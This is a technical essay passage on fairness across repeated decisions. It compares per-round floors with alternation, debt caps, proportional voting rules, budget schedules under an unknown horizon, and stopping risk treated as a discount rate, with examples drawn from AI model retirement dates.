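A system can sometimes combine fairness in each decision with fairness over many. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, consider permanent assemblies whose members change at regular intervals, such as the one in the German-speaking community of Belgium. In their introductory example, four groups make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the population, and each panel has four seats. The largest group gets two seats on every panel and the next largest gets one. The two smallest groups take turns with the fourth seat, so each is guaranteed a seat over every two panels.

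Their general method does not need a list of groups. It starts from a measure of distance between people, based on characteristics such as region and occupation, and treats any sufficiently large set of similar people as deserving representation. For ℓ panels of k members each, it works as follows:

1. Select ℓ · k people by a lottery that represents the whole population and gives everyone the same chance.
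2. Sort them into k clusters of ℓ similar people.
3. Assign one random member of each cluster to each panel.

Every panel then contains someone from each cluster, and all the panels together contain everyone selected in the first step. Kalaycı and Micha prove that both the individual panels and their union are approximately proportional. Define a group's diameter as the distance between its two most different members. If the group is large enough to deserve q seats on a panel, at least q panel members are within 26 times that diameter of someone in the group. For all panels combined, the factor is 6. These factors are worst-case limits, but they are large enough that representatives can be rather unlike the group they represent. The proof requires panels of equal size, and Kalaycı and Micha do not know whether a similar result holds for panels of different sizes. If representation is also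 required after every panel, their factors grow exponentially with the number of panels.

A similar result is possible when people repeatedly divide several items. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share, and envy-free up to one item if removing a single item from the envied share would end any envy. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023) shows that, with two people and an even number of rounds, a division can be efficient and envy-free overall while meeting a weakened version of the one-item standard in every round. *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (2026) reports that earlier algorithms for three or more people achieve the one-item standard every day and a looser proportional guarantee after the last day.

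Both approaches rely on having several things to distribute at once. If a round contains only one item, every allocation meets the one-item standard, because removing that item leaves nothing to envy. A city that chooses a single project each year is in the same position. If it instead chose two projects together every second year, it could give one to each district, and the amortised guarantee would become a floor in every decision. South might still wait for its project to be built, but the project's approval would no longer depend on a later decision.

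### Losses that later gains cannot repair

All the comparisons so far have added utilities over time, so that a gain of 10 next year cancels a loss of 10 this year. This is plausible for libraries and parks, but much less so where health, liberty or subsistence is at stake. Someone who dies because the ambulance came too late gains nothing from the next decision. A person wrongly detained for a year cannot get the year back, and extra food in April does not make up for a family going hungry in March.

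The ledger misses such losses partly because it records what each group is owed, while the harm falls on individuals. If North gets a clinic this year and South gets one next year, the ledger shows no remaining debt to South, but the second clinic cannot help the patients in South who died in the meantime.

A loss can also reduce the value of later gains. Suppose a district's gains from later decisions are permanently halved the first time it gets nothing, for example because untreated illness leaves residents unable to work. If the system alternates for four rounds, starting with North's project, North receives 10, 0, 5 and 0, and South receives 0, 5, 0 and 5. The total is 25, compared with 32 from four compromises. The floor now produces more welfare as well as protecting both districts, because alternation breaks the assumption that today's choice leaves later options unchanged.

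Without such lasting effects, efficiency is a serious argument for alternation. Suppose the utilities count lives saved by medical services. Over ten rounds, the compromise saves 80 people and alternation saves 100. The total for alternation already accounts for deaths in the waiting district, which scores 0. The floor therefore also leads to irreparable losses, but it spreads them more evenly and makes them harder to attribute to any one decision. Before knowing who would fall ill and when, residents of both districts would have reason to prefer alternation.

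If the utilities measure the losses correctly, irreparability alone is not enough to justify the floor. A defender of the floor must also claim that each person is entitled to a minimum that larger gains for others cannot outweigh. People who accept that claim may still think 20 additional deaths are too many to allow for its sake, or they may think such numbers should not decide the question. This disagreement is about ethics, so a longer horizon would not resolve it.

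In practice, the conflict is often smaller than the example suggests. In the example, only the compromise gives both districts anything, so a floor of 1 lowers average utility as much as a floor of 4. Suppose planners could add a basic emergency service for the losing district to each project, changing the utilities to 9 and 1. Alternating between the projects would then give each district an average of 5 and never less than 1. If 1 covers essential care, the floor doesn't lower the average at all. How much a floor lowers the average depends on whether planners can provide essentials separately from the disputed project.

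The floor must also apply to the decisions in which the harm occurs. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to train one shared model for the highest total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. They describe each person's preferences by a vector θ, and a model's effects by a vector ψ that averages the consequences of its choices over the decisions it is likely to face. The person's welfare is the product θ · ψ, so a minimum for each group is a linear constraint. Because ψ is an average, the constraint permits a severe loss in one decision if gains in others offset it. In the terms used here, it is an amortised guarantee, with no ledger for checking whether the expected gains arrive.

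Wojtowicz and colleagues consider kidney allocation as one application. Even a true per-decision floor may be impossible there, because a donor kidney cannot be divided between two patients and the next one may come too late for whoever has to wait. If the patients' claims are otherwise equal, a lottery at least gives both the same chance, and neither has to rely on a promise of later compensation that they may not live to receive.

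## Guarantees when nobody knows how many decisions remain

Alternation treats the two districts equally only if it stops after an even number of rounds. Suppose North's project comes first and each district has a guarantee of 4 per round.

| Rounds completed | North's total | South's total | Guaranteed to each | Debt to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
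| 4 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | 40 | 30 | 28 | 0 |

After t rounds, where t is odd, South has a total of 5(t − 1), so its debt is 4t − 5(t − 1), or 5 − t. That is 4 after the first round, 2 after the third and zero from the fifth onwards. Alternation gives South an average of 5 per round, and the surplus over the guaranteed 4 builds up until it covers a round in which South gets nothing. If the guarantee were 5, there would be no surplus, and South would be short by 5 after every odd round, however long the system ran.

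### No debt at any moment

An every-moment guarantee is an amortised guarantee that must hold whenever the sequence stops. In the example, each district must have at least 4t after t rounds, for every t. This looks weaker than a per-decision floor of 4, because a surplus from one round may cover a loss in another. In fact it permits exactly the same decisions:

1. After the first round, both districts need at least 4, and only the compromise gives both that much.
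2. Suppose the system has chosen the compromise in all t rounds so far. Each district then has exactly 4t.
3. After the next round, each needs 4t + 4, so each must gain at least 4 in that round. Again only the compromise will do.

The system must therefore choose the compromise every round, giving up 2 units of total welfare each time, even if it runs for a thousand rounds.

The proof concerns what the districts actually receive, rather than what they receive in expectation. If a coin toss decided which district went first and the districts then alternated, a guarantee of 4 would hold in expectation at every moment, but the district that lost the toss would have nothing if the system stopped after one round.

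### Debt caps and payment in advance

One solution is to permit some debt but cap it. With a guarantee of 4 per round and a cap of 4, the system can alternate from the start, since the debt to South never exceeds 4. South is then guaranteed at least 4t − 4 after t rounds. The possible shortfall of 4 matters a great deal after one round but very little after a hundred.

A cap of 3 would achieve nothing, because the first lost round creates a debt of 4 and compromises never produce a surplus that could reduce it. A cap also limits the size of a debt but not how long it lasts. If the system chose North's project once and the compromise in every later round, it would stay within the cap of 4 and never repay South. An operator that wants to rule this out also needs a repayment deadline.

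The other remedy is to compensate the districts in advance. Suppose the guarantee is an average of 3 per round and the system begins with three compromises. Each district then has 12 and is guaranteed 9. The system can now choose North's project, because South still has the 12 it is guaranteed after four rounds. If South's project follows, both districts have 22 and are guaranteed 15. From then on, each pair of projects gives a district 10 and raises its guaranteed total by only 6, so the system can alternate between their projects indefinitely without either district falling below its guarantee.

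A single condition covers both remedies. Let g be the guarantee per round, c the cap on debt and k the number of compromises before alternation begins. For g up to 4, alternation is possible if

k · (4 − g) + c ≥ g.

The left side is the credit each district has accumulated plus the notional debt it may owe itself, and the right side is how much it loses in its first lost round.

| Guarantee per round | Cap on debt | Compromises needed first | One-off cost in total welfare |
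|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | no number is enough | – |
| 3.5 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The cap places the whole risk of an early stop on the district that goes second. Compensating in advance spreads a small loss over both districts, but it lowers the level the system can guarantee. It also requires early rounds in which every group gets more than its guarantee, and a city with no decent compromise has no such rounds.

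The right size for a cap can depend on how many decisions there will be. Csóka's *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) describes a way to allocate one good repeatedly without money, in which players run up virtual debts to each other. A player whose debt reaches the cap gets nothing in any later round. The caps are proportional to √T · ln T, where T is the number of rounds, so the designer must know T. In a worked example, one player's fair share is 3⅔ per round, but the total the player can secure falls short of the fair total by about 10.26 · √T · ln T. Over 10,000 rounds, this leaves about 2.7 per round. Over 100 rounds, the shortfall exceeds the entire fair share, so the player is guaranteed nothing. Csóka conjectures that better techniques could reduce the shortfall to the order of ln T.

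### When to check

Whether alternation's guarantee holds also depends on when someone checks it. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose a framework for judging an AI system that serves people with conflicting preferences over many decisions. It has three parts: a measure of how well each person has fared so far, a filter that selects which moments count, and a function that combines the measurements into one score. A long-term evaluation happens only at the end, a periodic one after every p steps, and an anytime one after every step.

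Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. It records how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food, checks these numbers after every ten restaurants, and multiplies together the numbers from all the checks. Multiplying the districts' running totals over four rounds in the same way gives these scores.

| Policy | Check after round 4 | Check after rounds 2 and 4 | Check after every round |
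|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise every time | 256 | 16,384 | 37,748,736 |
| Alternating projects | 400 | 40,000 | 0 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. Alternation scores highest in the long-term and periodic comparisons but zero in the anytime one. South has nothing after the first round, and because the anytime score is a product, that single zero keeps it at zero whatever is decided later. Klassen and colleagues warn that a high anytime score may be "difficult or impossible" to achieve, depending on how one combines the measurements. Adding up debts would be less severe, giving shortfalls of 4 and 2.

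They recommend periodic checks for cases such as a robot that delivers goods to several people, some of whom appear neglected until it finishes its round. But if a system may stop without warning, periodic checks can miss a shortfall, because the score covers only completed periods. Suppose the districts alternate, the checks come every two rounds and the system stops after the third. Both districts are satisfied at the last check, and the score never includes South's shortfall of 2. A periodic guarantee therefore depends on the operator keeping a commitment to stop the system only at the end of a period.

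### Voting rules that need to know the length

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, sort voting rules for repeated decisions by the information they need. An online rule uses only past and present votes, so it can run when nobody knows how many decisions remain. A semi-online rule also needs the total number of rounds, and an offline rule needs the votes from every round before it makes any decision.

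Their online rule is Sequential Phragmén, based on a method that the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for parliamentary elections. Every decision creates a load of 1, which the supporters of the winning option share. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest load on any of its supporters as low as possible. People who have won many times tend to carry heavier loads, so they get lower priority. In the city with 60 residents in North and 40 in South, the rule produces the same ten winners as Perpetual PAV if ties again go to North.

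The semi-online rule is the Method of Equal Shares. Everyone starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs n/T, where n is the number of voters and T the number of rounds. The supporters of an option split its cost, and the rule picks the option that is cheapest per supporter. With 100 residents and ten rounds, a decision costs 10. North's residents would each pay 1/6 for their project and South's would each pay 1/4, so North wins the first six rounds and runs out of money. South wins the last four, which gives the same final result of six to four, but if the system stops after six rounds, South has won nothing.

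A wrong estimate of the number of rounds has a similar effect. If the operator plans for 20 rounds, each decision costs 5 and North can afford twelve wins. If the system stops after ten rounds, North will have won all ten.

Chandak and colleagues prove that Sequential Phragmén satisfies proportional justified representation. Because the rule doesn't use the total number of rounds, the guarantee holds after every round. South, which always votes as a block, therefore wins at least 0.4t of the first t rounds, rounded down. The rounding has the same effect as a debt cap. After one round South is entitled to 0.4 of a win, which rounds down to zero, so the rule can make South wait without violating the guarantee. Without rounding, the guarantee would be impossible, as the debt-free guarantee of 4 is for a city with no compromise.

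Perpetual PAV is online too, but Chandak and colleagues point to a counterexample to its proportionality when people approve several options.

An online rule can fail extended justified representation, which requires that at least one member of a group personally gets the full number of wins the group deserves. Proportional justified representation is weaker and allows those wins to be spread thinly among the members, since each win needs to satisfy only one of them. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten voters and ten rounds in which six people always approve the same option and deserve six wins. Sequential Phragmén alternates between two other options, and each of the six likes only five of the results.

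| Rule | Must know in advance | Strongest of these guarantees it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | nothing | proportional justified representation, after every round |
| Method of Equal Shares | number of rounds | extended justified representation, but only for groups that agree in every round |
| Proportional approval voting | all votes in all rounds | extended justified representation |

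Nobody knows whether an online rule could match the Method of Equal Shares on groups that always agree. Chandak and colleagues show that finding such a rule would settle a major open problem about electing committees. For groups that agree only some of the time, knowing the number of rounds is not enough without knowing future votes. Chandak and colleagues cite a proof by Elkind and colleagues that no semi-online rule can fully meet the stricter standard for these groups.

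Another of their examples shows why postponement is risky even when the number of rounds is known. Seventy voters agree in all ten rounds. The other thirty agree on one option for the first seven rounds, then each want something different. The Method of Equal Shares gives the first seven rounds to the seventy because their option costs each supporter less. The thirty still have all their money but no longer have a common option to spend it on, and the usual ways of filling the remaining rounds also give those to the seventy. The thirty end with no wins, although their size and seven rounds of agreement entitle them to two.

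The online rule may lose little in practice. In simulations of 50 rounds, Sequential Phragmén usually ranked second in average satisfaction, behind proportional approval voting and slightly ahead of the Method of Equal Shares, though the differences were mostly small. These simulations ran to their planned end, so they do not measure what happens when a semi-online rule stops early.

### A fixed fund and an uncertain end

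In the two-district example, choosing North's project today leaves South's project available tomorrow. Not knowing how many decisions remain is a bigger problem when compensation comes from a fixed fund, such as 100 units of money for the system's whole life, because money spent now is not available later, and money left over when the system stops has helped nobody.

Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2023), in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*, study a decision maker who has a fixed budget B, receives requests one at a time and decides how much to spend on each. The number of requests, T, is unknown but lies between τ1 and τ2. Balseiro and colleagues compare the total reward with the hindsight optimum, the most that anyone could have achieved by knowing T and all the requests beforehand. A method's competitive ratio is the fraction of this optimum that it achieves in the worst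 case.

The obvious approach is to guess a horizon T* and plan for it. Let spending x on a request bring a reward of x^r, with r between 0 and 1. Such a reward is concave, meaning that each further unit brings less than the one before, so the best plan spreads the budget evenly and spends B/T* per round. The fraction of the hindsight optimum is then

- (τ1/T*)^r if the sequence stops at τ1, because much of the budget is unspent,
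- (T*/τ2)^(1 − r) if it continues to τ2, because the budget runs out early.

Suppose the fund is 100, the system will make between 10 and 1,000 decisions, and the operator guesses 100. The operator then spends 1 per decision. If the system stops after 10 decisions, nine tenths of the fund is unused, and with r close to 1, nearly nine tenths of the possible benefit is lost. If the system makes 1,000 decisions, the last 900 get nothing. With r close to 0, a tiny payment does almost as much good as a large one, so nearly nine tenths of the possible benefit is lost again. A higher guess makes the first case worse, and a lower guess makes the second worse. The guaranteed fraction of the possible benefit can therefore never exceed 1/√(τ2/τ1), which here is 0.1.

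A standard method in online algorithms is to plan for a short horizon and, each time the sequence runs past it, restart with a horizon twice as long. This fails here because the first plan uses up the whole budget.

Balseiro and colleagues instead let spending decline over time. Their simple schedule sets these targets for round t:

- B / (τ1 · (1 + ln(τ2/τ1))) for each of the first τ1 rounds,
- B / (t · (1 + ln(τ2/τ1))) for each later round.

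With a fund of 100 and between 10 and 1,000 rounds, this means spending about 1.78 in each of the first ten rounds, 0.89 in round 20, 0.18 in round 100 and 0.018 in round 1,000. An operator who knew that the system would stop after T rounds would spend 100/T in each. Whatever T is, spending under the schedule is at least 1/(1 + ln 100), or about 18 per cent, of that amount in every round. With concave rewards, 18 per cent of the spending brings at least 18 per cent of the reward.

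When requests vary, the algorithm also sets a penalty for each unit of budget it uses. It spends on each request only as much as the reward justifies, given that penalty, then raises the penalty if spending is above target and lowers it if below. This version doesn't need concave rewards, but its guarantee is approximate and improves as the horizon and the budget grow.

No method can avoid the decline. To stay at a fixed fraction of the hindsight optimum for every possible T, the decision maker must spend an amount proportional to 1/t in each additional round t. These amounts total roughly ln(τ2/τ1), while the budget stays the same, so the fraction must fall as the range widens. For large ranges, the best possible fraction is at most e · ln(ln(τ2/τ1)) / ln(τ2/τ1). This bound shrinks at the same rate as the schedule's guarantee, apart from the slowly growing double logarithm.

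| τ2/τ1 | Most that one guessed horizon can guarantee | Guarantee of the simple schedule | Upper limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The last column evaluates the more precise form of the theorem for a large τ1. The gap between the last two columns shows that the theorem is mainly about the rate of decline and leaves room for better schedules. Balseiro and colleagues compute the best targets for their algorithm directly, and for a range of 10 to 100 rounds these guarantee 0.54. With no upper limit on the number of rounds, however, no method can guarantee any positive fraction. Nor does it help in general to know how likely each length is, since the limit also holds when the horizon comes from a known probability distribution. (A constant, known stopping risk is a special case with simpler mathematics.)

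A prediction of the horizon can help if the operator doesn't rely on it completely. Balseiro and colleagues let the operator choose what fraction of the optimum to guarantee for every horizon, then find the schedule that does best if the prediction is right. If the horizon is between 10 and 100 rounds and the prediction is 55, an operator who trusts the prediction fully spends evenly over 55 rounds. This achieves the optimum if the prediction is right, but the guarantee is only 0.18 because the system might stop after ten rounds. Ignoring the prediction raises the guarantee to 0.54, and the operator can also choose any guarantee between the two.

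How much of this applies to compensation depends on where the compensation comes from. The impossibility result carries over to a fixed fund with diminishing returns, for instance when a losing district's first extra bus matters more than its tenth. Without diminishing returns and with identical requests, the problem would disappear, since the operator could spend the whole fund during the τ1 rounds that it knows will happen. (Balseiro and colleagues extend the result to rewards that are proportional to spending but vary at random, where spending early means missing better opportunities later.)

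The result does not apply to compensation by taking turns. Taking turns needs no fund, because each round brings a new decision that can go to South, so a debt cap of 4 works in the two-district example even with no upper limit on the horizon.

The positive result assumes a fixed fund and requests that are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but claims for compensation depend on who lost earlier decisions. It also measures only total reward, so it would permit a schedule that spent everything on North. The declining schedule is therefore only an analogy for compensation. Like payment in advance, it moves benefits towards the rounds most likely to happen.

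### How long deployed models last

An operator that builds on a commercial AI model does not control the horizon alone, because the developer decides when to withdraw the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to El Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026). It then scheduled the model's removal from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for 14 October, 174 days after release. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that developers could keep using it through the API, which lets other software call the model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that it was still available there on 1 December, with no shutdown date. By then OpenAI had also scheduled GPT-5.6's removal from ChatGPT for 23 December and announced that it would generally retire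 models "two generations back", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

The same model can thus have two very different horizons. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026, but API access was due to continue until 11 December, sixteen months after release. End dates can also change. OpenAI (2026) says it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 appeared, restored it after paying users complained, and then scheduled its retirement for 13 February 2026.

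OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models in the API and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Notice in ChatGPT can be shorter. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) mentions 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Anthropic gives some of its Claude models "not sooner than" dates, which TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) describes as the earliest a retirement could happen.

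Notice periods and earliest dates give a lower limit on the horizon (τ1) but no upper limit (τ2), so an operator with a fixed compensation fund would have to set its own end date before it could promise any fraction of the hindsight optimum. Taking turns requires only enough notice to repay the debt. A debt of 4 to South takes one decision to repay, so notice that covers one more decision is enough. With monthly decisions, six months' notice would leave time to clear a debt of up to 36 to one district, at 6 per round. Under the safety exception, however, a model that OpenAI withdraws in a hurry may make no further decisions, so the cap should be no higher than the loss that a district could accept permanently.

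The number of decisions a model can make before it is replaced also depends on how often it decides. A system that used GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT to schedule weekly repairs could have made about 25 decisions between April and October, well past the point where alternation no longer leaves anyone short. A city that chooses one large project a year would have made at most one, so a later model would almost always have to settle any debt, provided that the operator carried the ledger over.

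## A constant risk of stopping works as a discount rate

An operator that cannot name an end date for its system may still be able to estimate how likely the system is to stop after any given round. Suppose this stopping risk, p, is the same every time and has nothing to do with what the system decides. After today's round, the next one follows with probability 1 − p, the one after that with probability (1 − p)², and the one k rounds from now with probability (1 − p)^k. If South would gain u in that later round, the promise of it has an expected value today of

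(1 − p)^k · u.

At p = 0.1, a project worth 10 is therefore worth 9 if South waits one round for it and 7.29 if South waits three. The expected number of rounds, including today's, is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p, or ten. If the system is still running after 50 rounds, the expected number remaining is still ten, because the risk of stopping does not depend on the system's age.

Economists use the same arithmetic for impatience. They multiply a benefit by a fixed discount factor for each period of delay, and a factor of 1 − p gives exactly the values above. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, use this equivalence for a seller who offers the same buyer a new item every day. Their analysis is the same whether the game goes on forever with a discount factor of 1 − δ or stops after each round with probability δ, without discounting. They consider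 the random end more realistic than a fixed number of days, since buyers and sellers often don't know how many times they will deal with each other.

### Games that may stop and lives that may end

The idea goes back to *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953), which concerns two players whose moves determine what one pays the other and what situation they face next. *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) explains that every pair of moves in Shapley's model also carries some probability of ending the game, and that games with discounting are a special case. The risk of stopping keeps the totals finite. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) shows that if no payment exceeds M and the stopping risk is never below s, the expected total is at most M/s. In the two-district example, total welfare is at most 10 per round, so at p = 0.1 the expected total is at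 most 100 under any policy.

Economists reached the same result by thinking about death. Menahem Yaari's 1965 work on saving brought uncertain lifetimes into the theory of consumption, and Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, credits it with the insight that survival and time preference play symmetrical roles. If β is the factor by which a person values a certain benefit less for each round of delay, a benefit k rounds away is worth

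β^k · (1 − p)^k · u.

Halevy's "lifetime" also covers the chance that somebody breaks a promise. Only the product of the impatience factor β and the probability of continuing affects choices, so an observer cannot separate the two by watching what an operator chooses. An operator that values next round's benefits at 80 per cent of today's might see a 20 per cent chance of stopping and have no impatience, or it might see a 10 per cent chance of stopping and have a β of about 0.89 (0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8). Below, β is 1 unless the text says otherwise, so only the stopping risk counts.

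### When waiting beats the floor

Suppose the districts alternate and North always goes first. In each pair of rounds, South gets nothing and then 10, provided that the second round happens. Under a floor of 4 it would get 4 at once and another 4 if the second round happens. Alternation is at least as good for South in expectation if

10(1 − p) ≥ 4 + 4(1 − p),

which simplifies to 1 − p ≥ 2/3. Later pairs repeat the comparison, scaled down by the probability of reaching them, so the condition also holds for the whole sequence.

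| Stopping risk | North's expected total | South's expected total | Either district under the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 502.5 | 497.5 | 400 |
| 10% | 52.6 | 47.4 | 40 |
| 33⅓% | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 6.7 | 8 |

If the floor is g instead of 4, the survival probability must be at least g/(10 − g). A floor of 3 requires about 43 per cent, and a floor of 4.5 requires about 82 per cent. With a floor of 5, South loses by going second if there is any risk at all.

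### Interest on a debt

If the chance of stopping makes a later payment worth less, the operator can make up for it by promising more. A debt of D that it settles k rounds later must have grown to

D / (1 − p)^k,

so that its expected value is still D. This amounts to interest at a factor of 1/(1 − p) per round, or about 11 per cent when p = 0.1. Ordinary lending works similarly. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes that a creditor should demand interest in line with the risk of default.

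Suppose the system chooses North's project, which leaves a debt of 4 to South, and then chooses compromises until South's turn comes. The compromises cover the current guarantee but not the interest on the debt.

| Rounds South waits for its project | Debt at p = 0.1 | Left after one win, which gives 6 above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.94 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.49 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.10 | 0.10 |

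One win covers the debt after three rounds but not after four. At a stopping risk of 1 per cent, it would still cover the debt after 40. At a risk of one third, the debt reaches exactly 6 after one round, so one third is again the threshold for alternation.

Interest also limits how large a debt can become before it is impossible to repay. If South won every future round, it would get 6 above the floor each time, for an expected total of 6(1 − p)/p, or 54 at p = 0.1. Eight of North's projects in a row create a debt of 47.6, including interest, which South could still recover. A ninth raises the debt to 56.9, above that limit, and from then on interest adds more each round than a win can remove. At a stopping risk of one third, the limit is only 12.

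Blanchard and Jaillet's promised utilities work the same way, with their discount factor γ in place of 1 − p. Blanchard and Jaillet also show that most of their results carry over to a known horizon of T rounds if 1 − γ is about 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors, which fits the expected length of 1/p. The discounted and known-horizon results differ when several parties often value the resource exactly equally. With discounting, the welfare loss per round then becomes exponentially small as γ approaches 1, but with a known horizon it cannot shrink faster than 1/T, because in the last round the planner has no later decisions to use as rewards.

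### Fair on average, short in fact

Interest makes a promise fair in expectation, but South still gets nothing if the system stops before paying. At p = 0.1, a debt of 4 due in three rounds gives South a 73 per cent chance of collecting 5.49 and a 27 per cent chance of collecting nothing. If the debt were due in 20 rounds, South would have a 12 per cent chance of collecting about 33. Both promises have an expected value of 4, so they are equally good under the interest formula.

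Simple alternation repays South promptly, but still leaves it short of its guarantee if the system stops after the first or third round. With a stopping risk of p, the probability of this is p + p(1 − p)². At p = 0.1 that is 18 per cent, even though South's expected total is 47.4, compared with 40 under the floor. At a stopping risk of one third, South's expected total is the same under alternation as under the floor, but alternation leaves it short of its guarantee 48 per cent of the time.

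Tossing a coin to decide who goes first would give each district an expected total of 5/p, which is more than the floor's 4/p at any stopping risk. But at p = 0.5, the district that lost the toss would be better off with the compromise from then on.

How much this matters depends on South's attitude to risk. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) derives constant discounting from a constant risk for a recipient who is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a certain 4 and a gamble that averages 4. If South instead valued an amount by its square root, a payment due in three rounds would have to be about 7.5, rather than 5.49, to be worth as much as 4 now, and one win could not cover it. An operator that wants to limit actual shortfalls therefore needs a debt cap or payment in advance as well as interest.

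### When nobody knows the risk

So far we have assumed that the operator knows p. Suppose instead that the operator thinks the stopping risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 20 per cent. Applying the average, 11 per cent, to every round would understate the chance of a long run.

| Rounds from now | Chance of getting there if p is 11% | Chance averaged over both risks | Stopping risk in the round reached |
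|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| 5 | 56% | 62% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 31% | 46% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 10% | 34% | 2.3% |

A system with a 20 per cent risk seldom lasts ten rounds, so one that does probably has the lower risk. The effective discount rate therefore falls with delay. Sozou showed that averaging over an exponential distribution of possible risks with mean k produces a hyperbolic discount function, 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay. If k is 0.1, a benefit ten periods away keeps half its value, compared with 37 per cent under a constant risk of 0.1.

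The correct interest factor for the ledger is 1 divided by the averaged chance of survival. With this factor, a debt of 4 grows to about 8.7 after ten rounds. If interest were instead based on a constant 11 per cent risk of stopping per round, the debt would grow to 12.8, and North would have to give up extra rounds for a risk that had become less likely as the system survived.

Falling discount rates can lead people to make plans and later abandon them. Halevy shows that this need not happen when the cause is a risk of not surviving. A decision maker who updates beliefs correctly will stick to the original plan as long as pure time preference is constant, whatever pattern the risk follows. The table shows why. Today's plan already uses a risk of 4.1 per cent for round ten, which is the same estimate the operator will have if it gets there. Halevy contrasts this with a related model by Martin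 Weitzman, in which the discount rate itself is constant but unknown, and choices are inconsistent. The models differ because reaching round ten is evidence about the stopping risk, but not about how much the future ought to count.

The risk can also rise with age, as it does for people. In Halevy's model of mortality, the risk of death grows every year for a person of given frailty, but each year survived is also evidence that the person is less frail than average, and either effect can dominate. Commercial AI models probably become more likely to be withdrawn as their successors appear. Once a developer has announced a retirement date, a constant p describes the risk poorly, because stopping is unlikely before that date and almost certain on it. An operator should charge little interest for delays within the notice period and allow no debt to run past it, unless the next system will take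 over the ledger.

### When the operator chooses the moment

The equivalence also assumes that the chance of stopping doesn't depend on who is waiting. An operator that decides when to stop can break this assumption, even if it isn't trying to avoid a debt. Suppose it reviews the system only after North's projects, when South's complaints are loudest. The following three stopping patterns all give an expected length of four rounds, so each district could expect 16 under the floor.

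| Stopping risk | North's expected total | South's expected total | Chance that South gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% after every round | 22.9 | 17.1 | 25% |
| 40% after North's projects, none after South's | 25 | 15 | 40% |
| None after North's projects, 50% after South's | 20 | 20 | 0% |

Whether alternation or the floor is better for South depends only on the risk of stopping between South's loss and its repayment. An operator that used the average risk of 25 per cent would conclude that alternation was better for South, even though the floor would be better under the second pattern. The interest on a debt must therefore reflect the chance of stopping while that debt is outstanding. Shapley's original model allows this because its stopping probabilities can vary with the situation and the players' moves, which a single discount factor cannot represent.

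In the third pattern, the operator stops the system only at the end of a pair, so the guarantee holds in fact rather than just in expectation, at least at the moment of stopping. The operator may be unable to follow this pattern if the system proves unsafe or the developer withdraws the underlying model.

South may not know which pattern it faces. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) model doubt about a promise's credibility as a decay rate added to pure time preference, and find that the resulting discount rate falls as the wait gets longer. By analogy, a district that distrusts the operator would want more interest than the official stopping risk implies, particularly for short delays. But higher interest increases the debt, which may give the operator more reason to stop the system, depending on what binds it to pay.

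### Groups that discount differently

A shared stopping risk affects both districts equally, but they may still differ in how much they mind waiting. That difference causes a problem even when the system is certain to continue. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem with a person torn between work and play, and the same numbers can describe two districts. North is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a project worth 0.5 each time. South is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a project worth 0.3 each time. Adding up the discounted values gives these totals.

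| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| North's project every time | 1.00 |
| South's project every time | 3.00 |
| North's once, then South's forever | 3.20 |
| North's twice, then South's forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to choose North's project today and South's from tomorrow on. But if the system restarts the calculation each day, it gets the same answer every time. It then chooses North's project every day and never switches to South's, which is the worst of the four plans.

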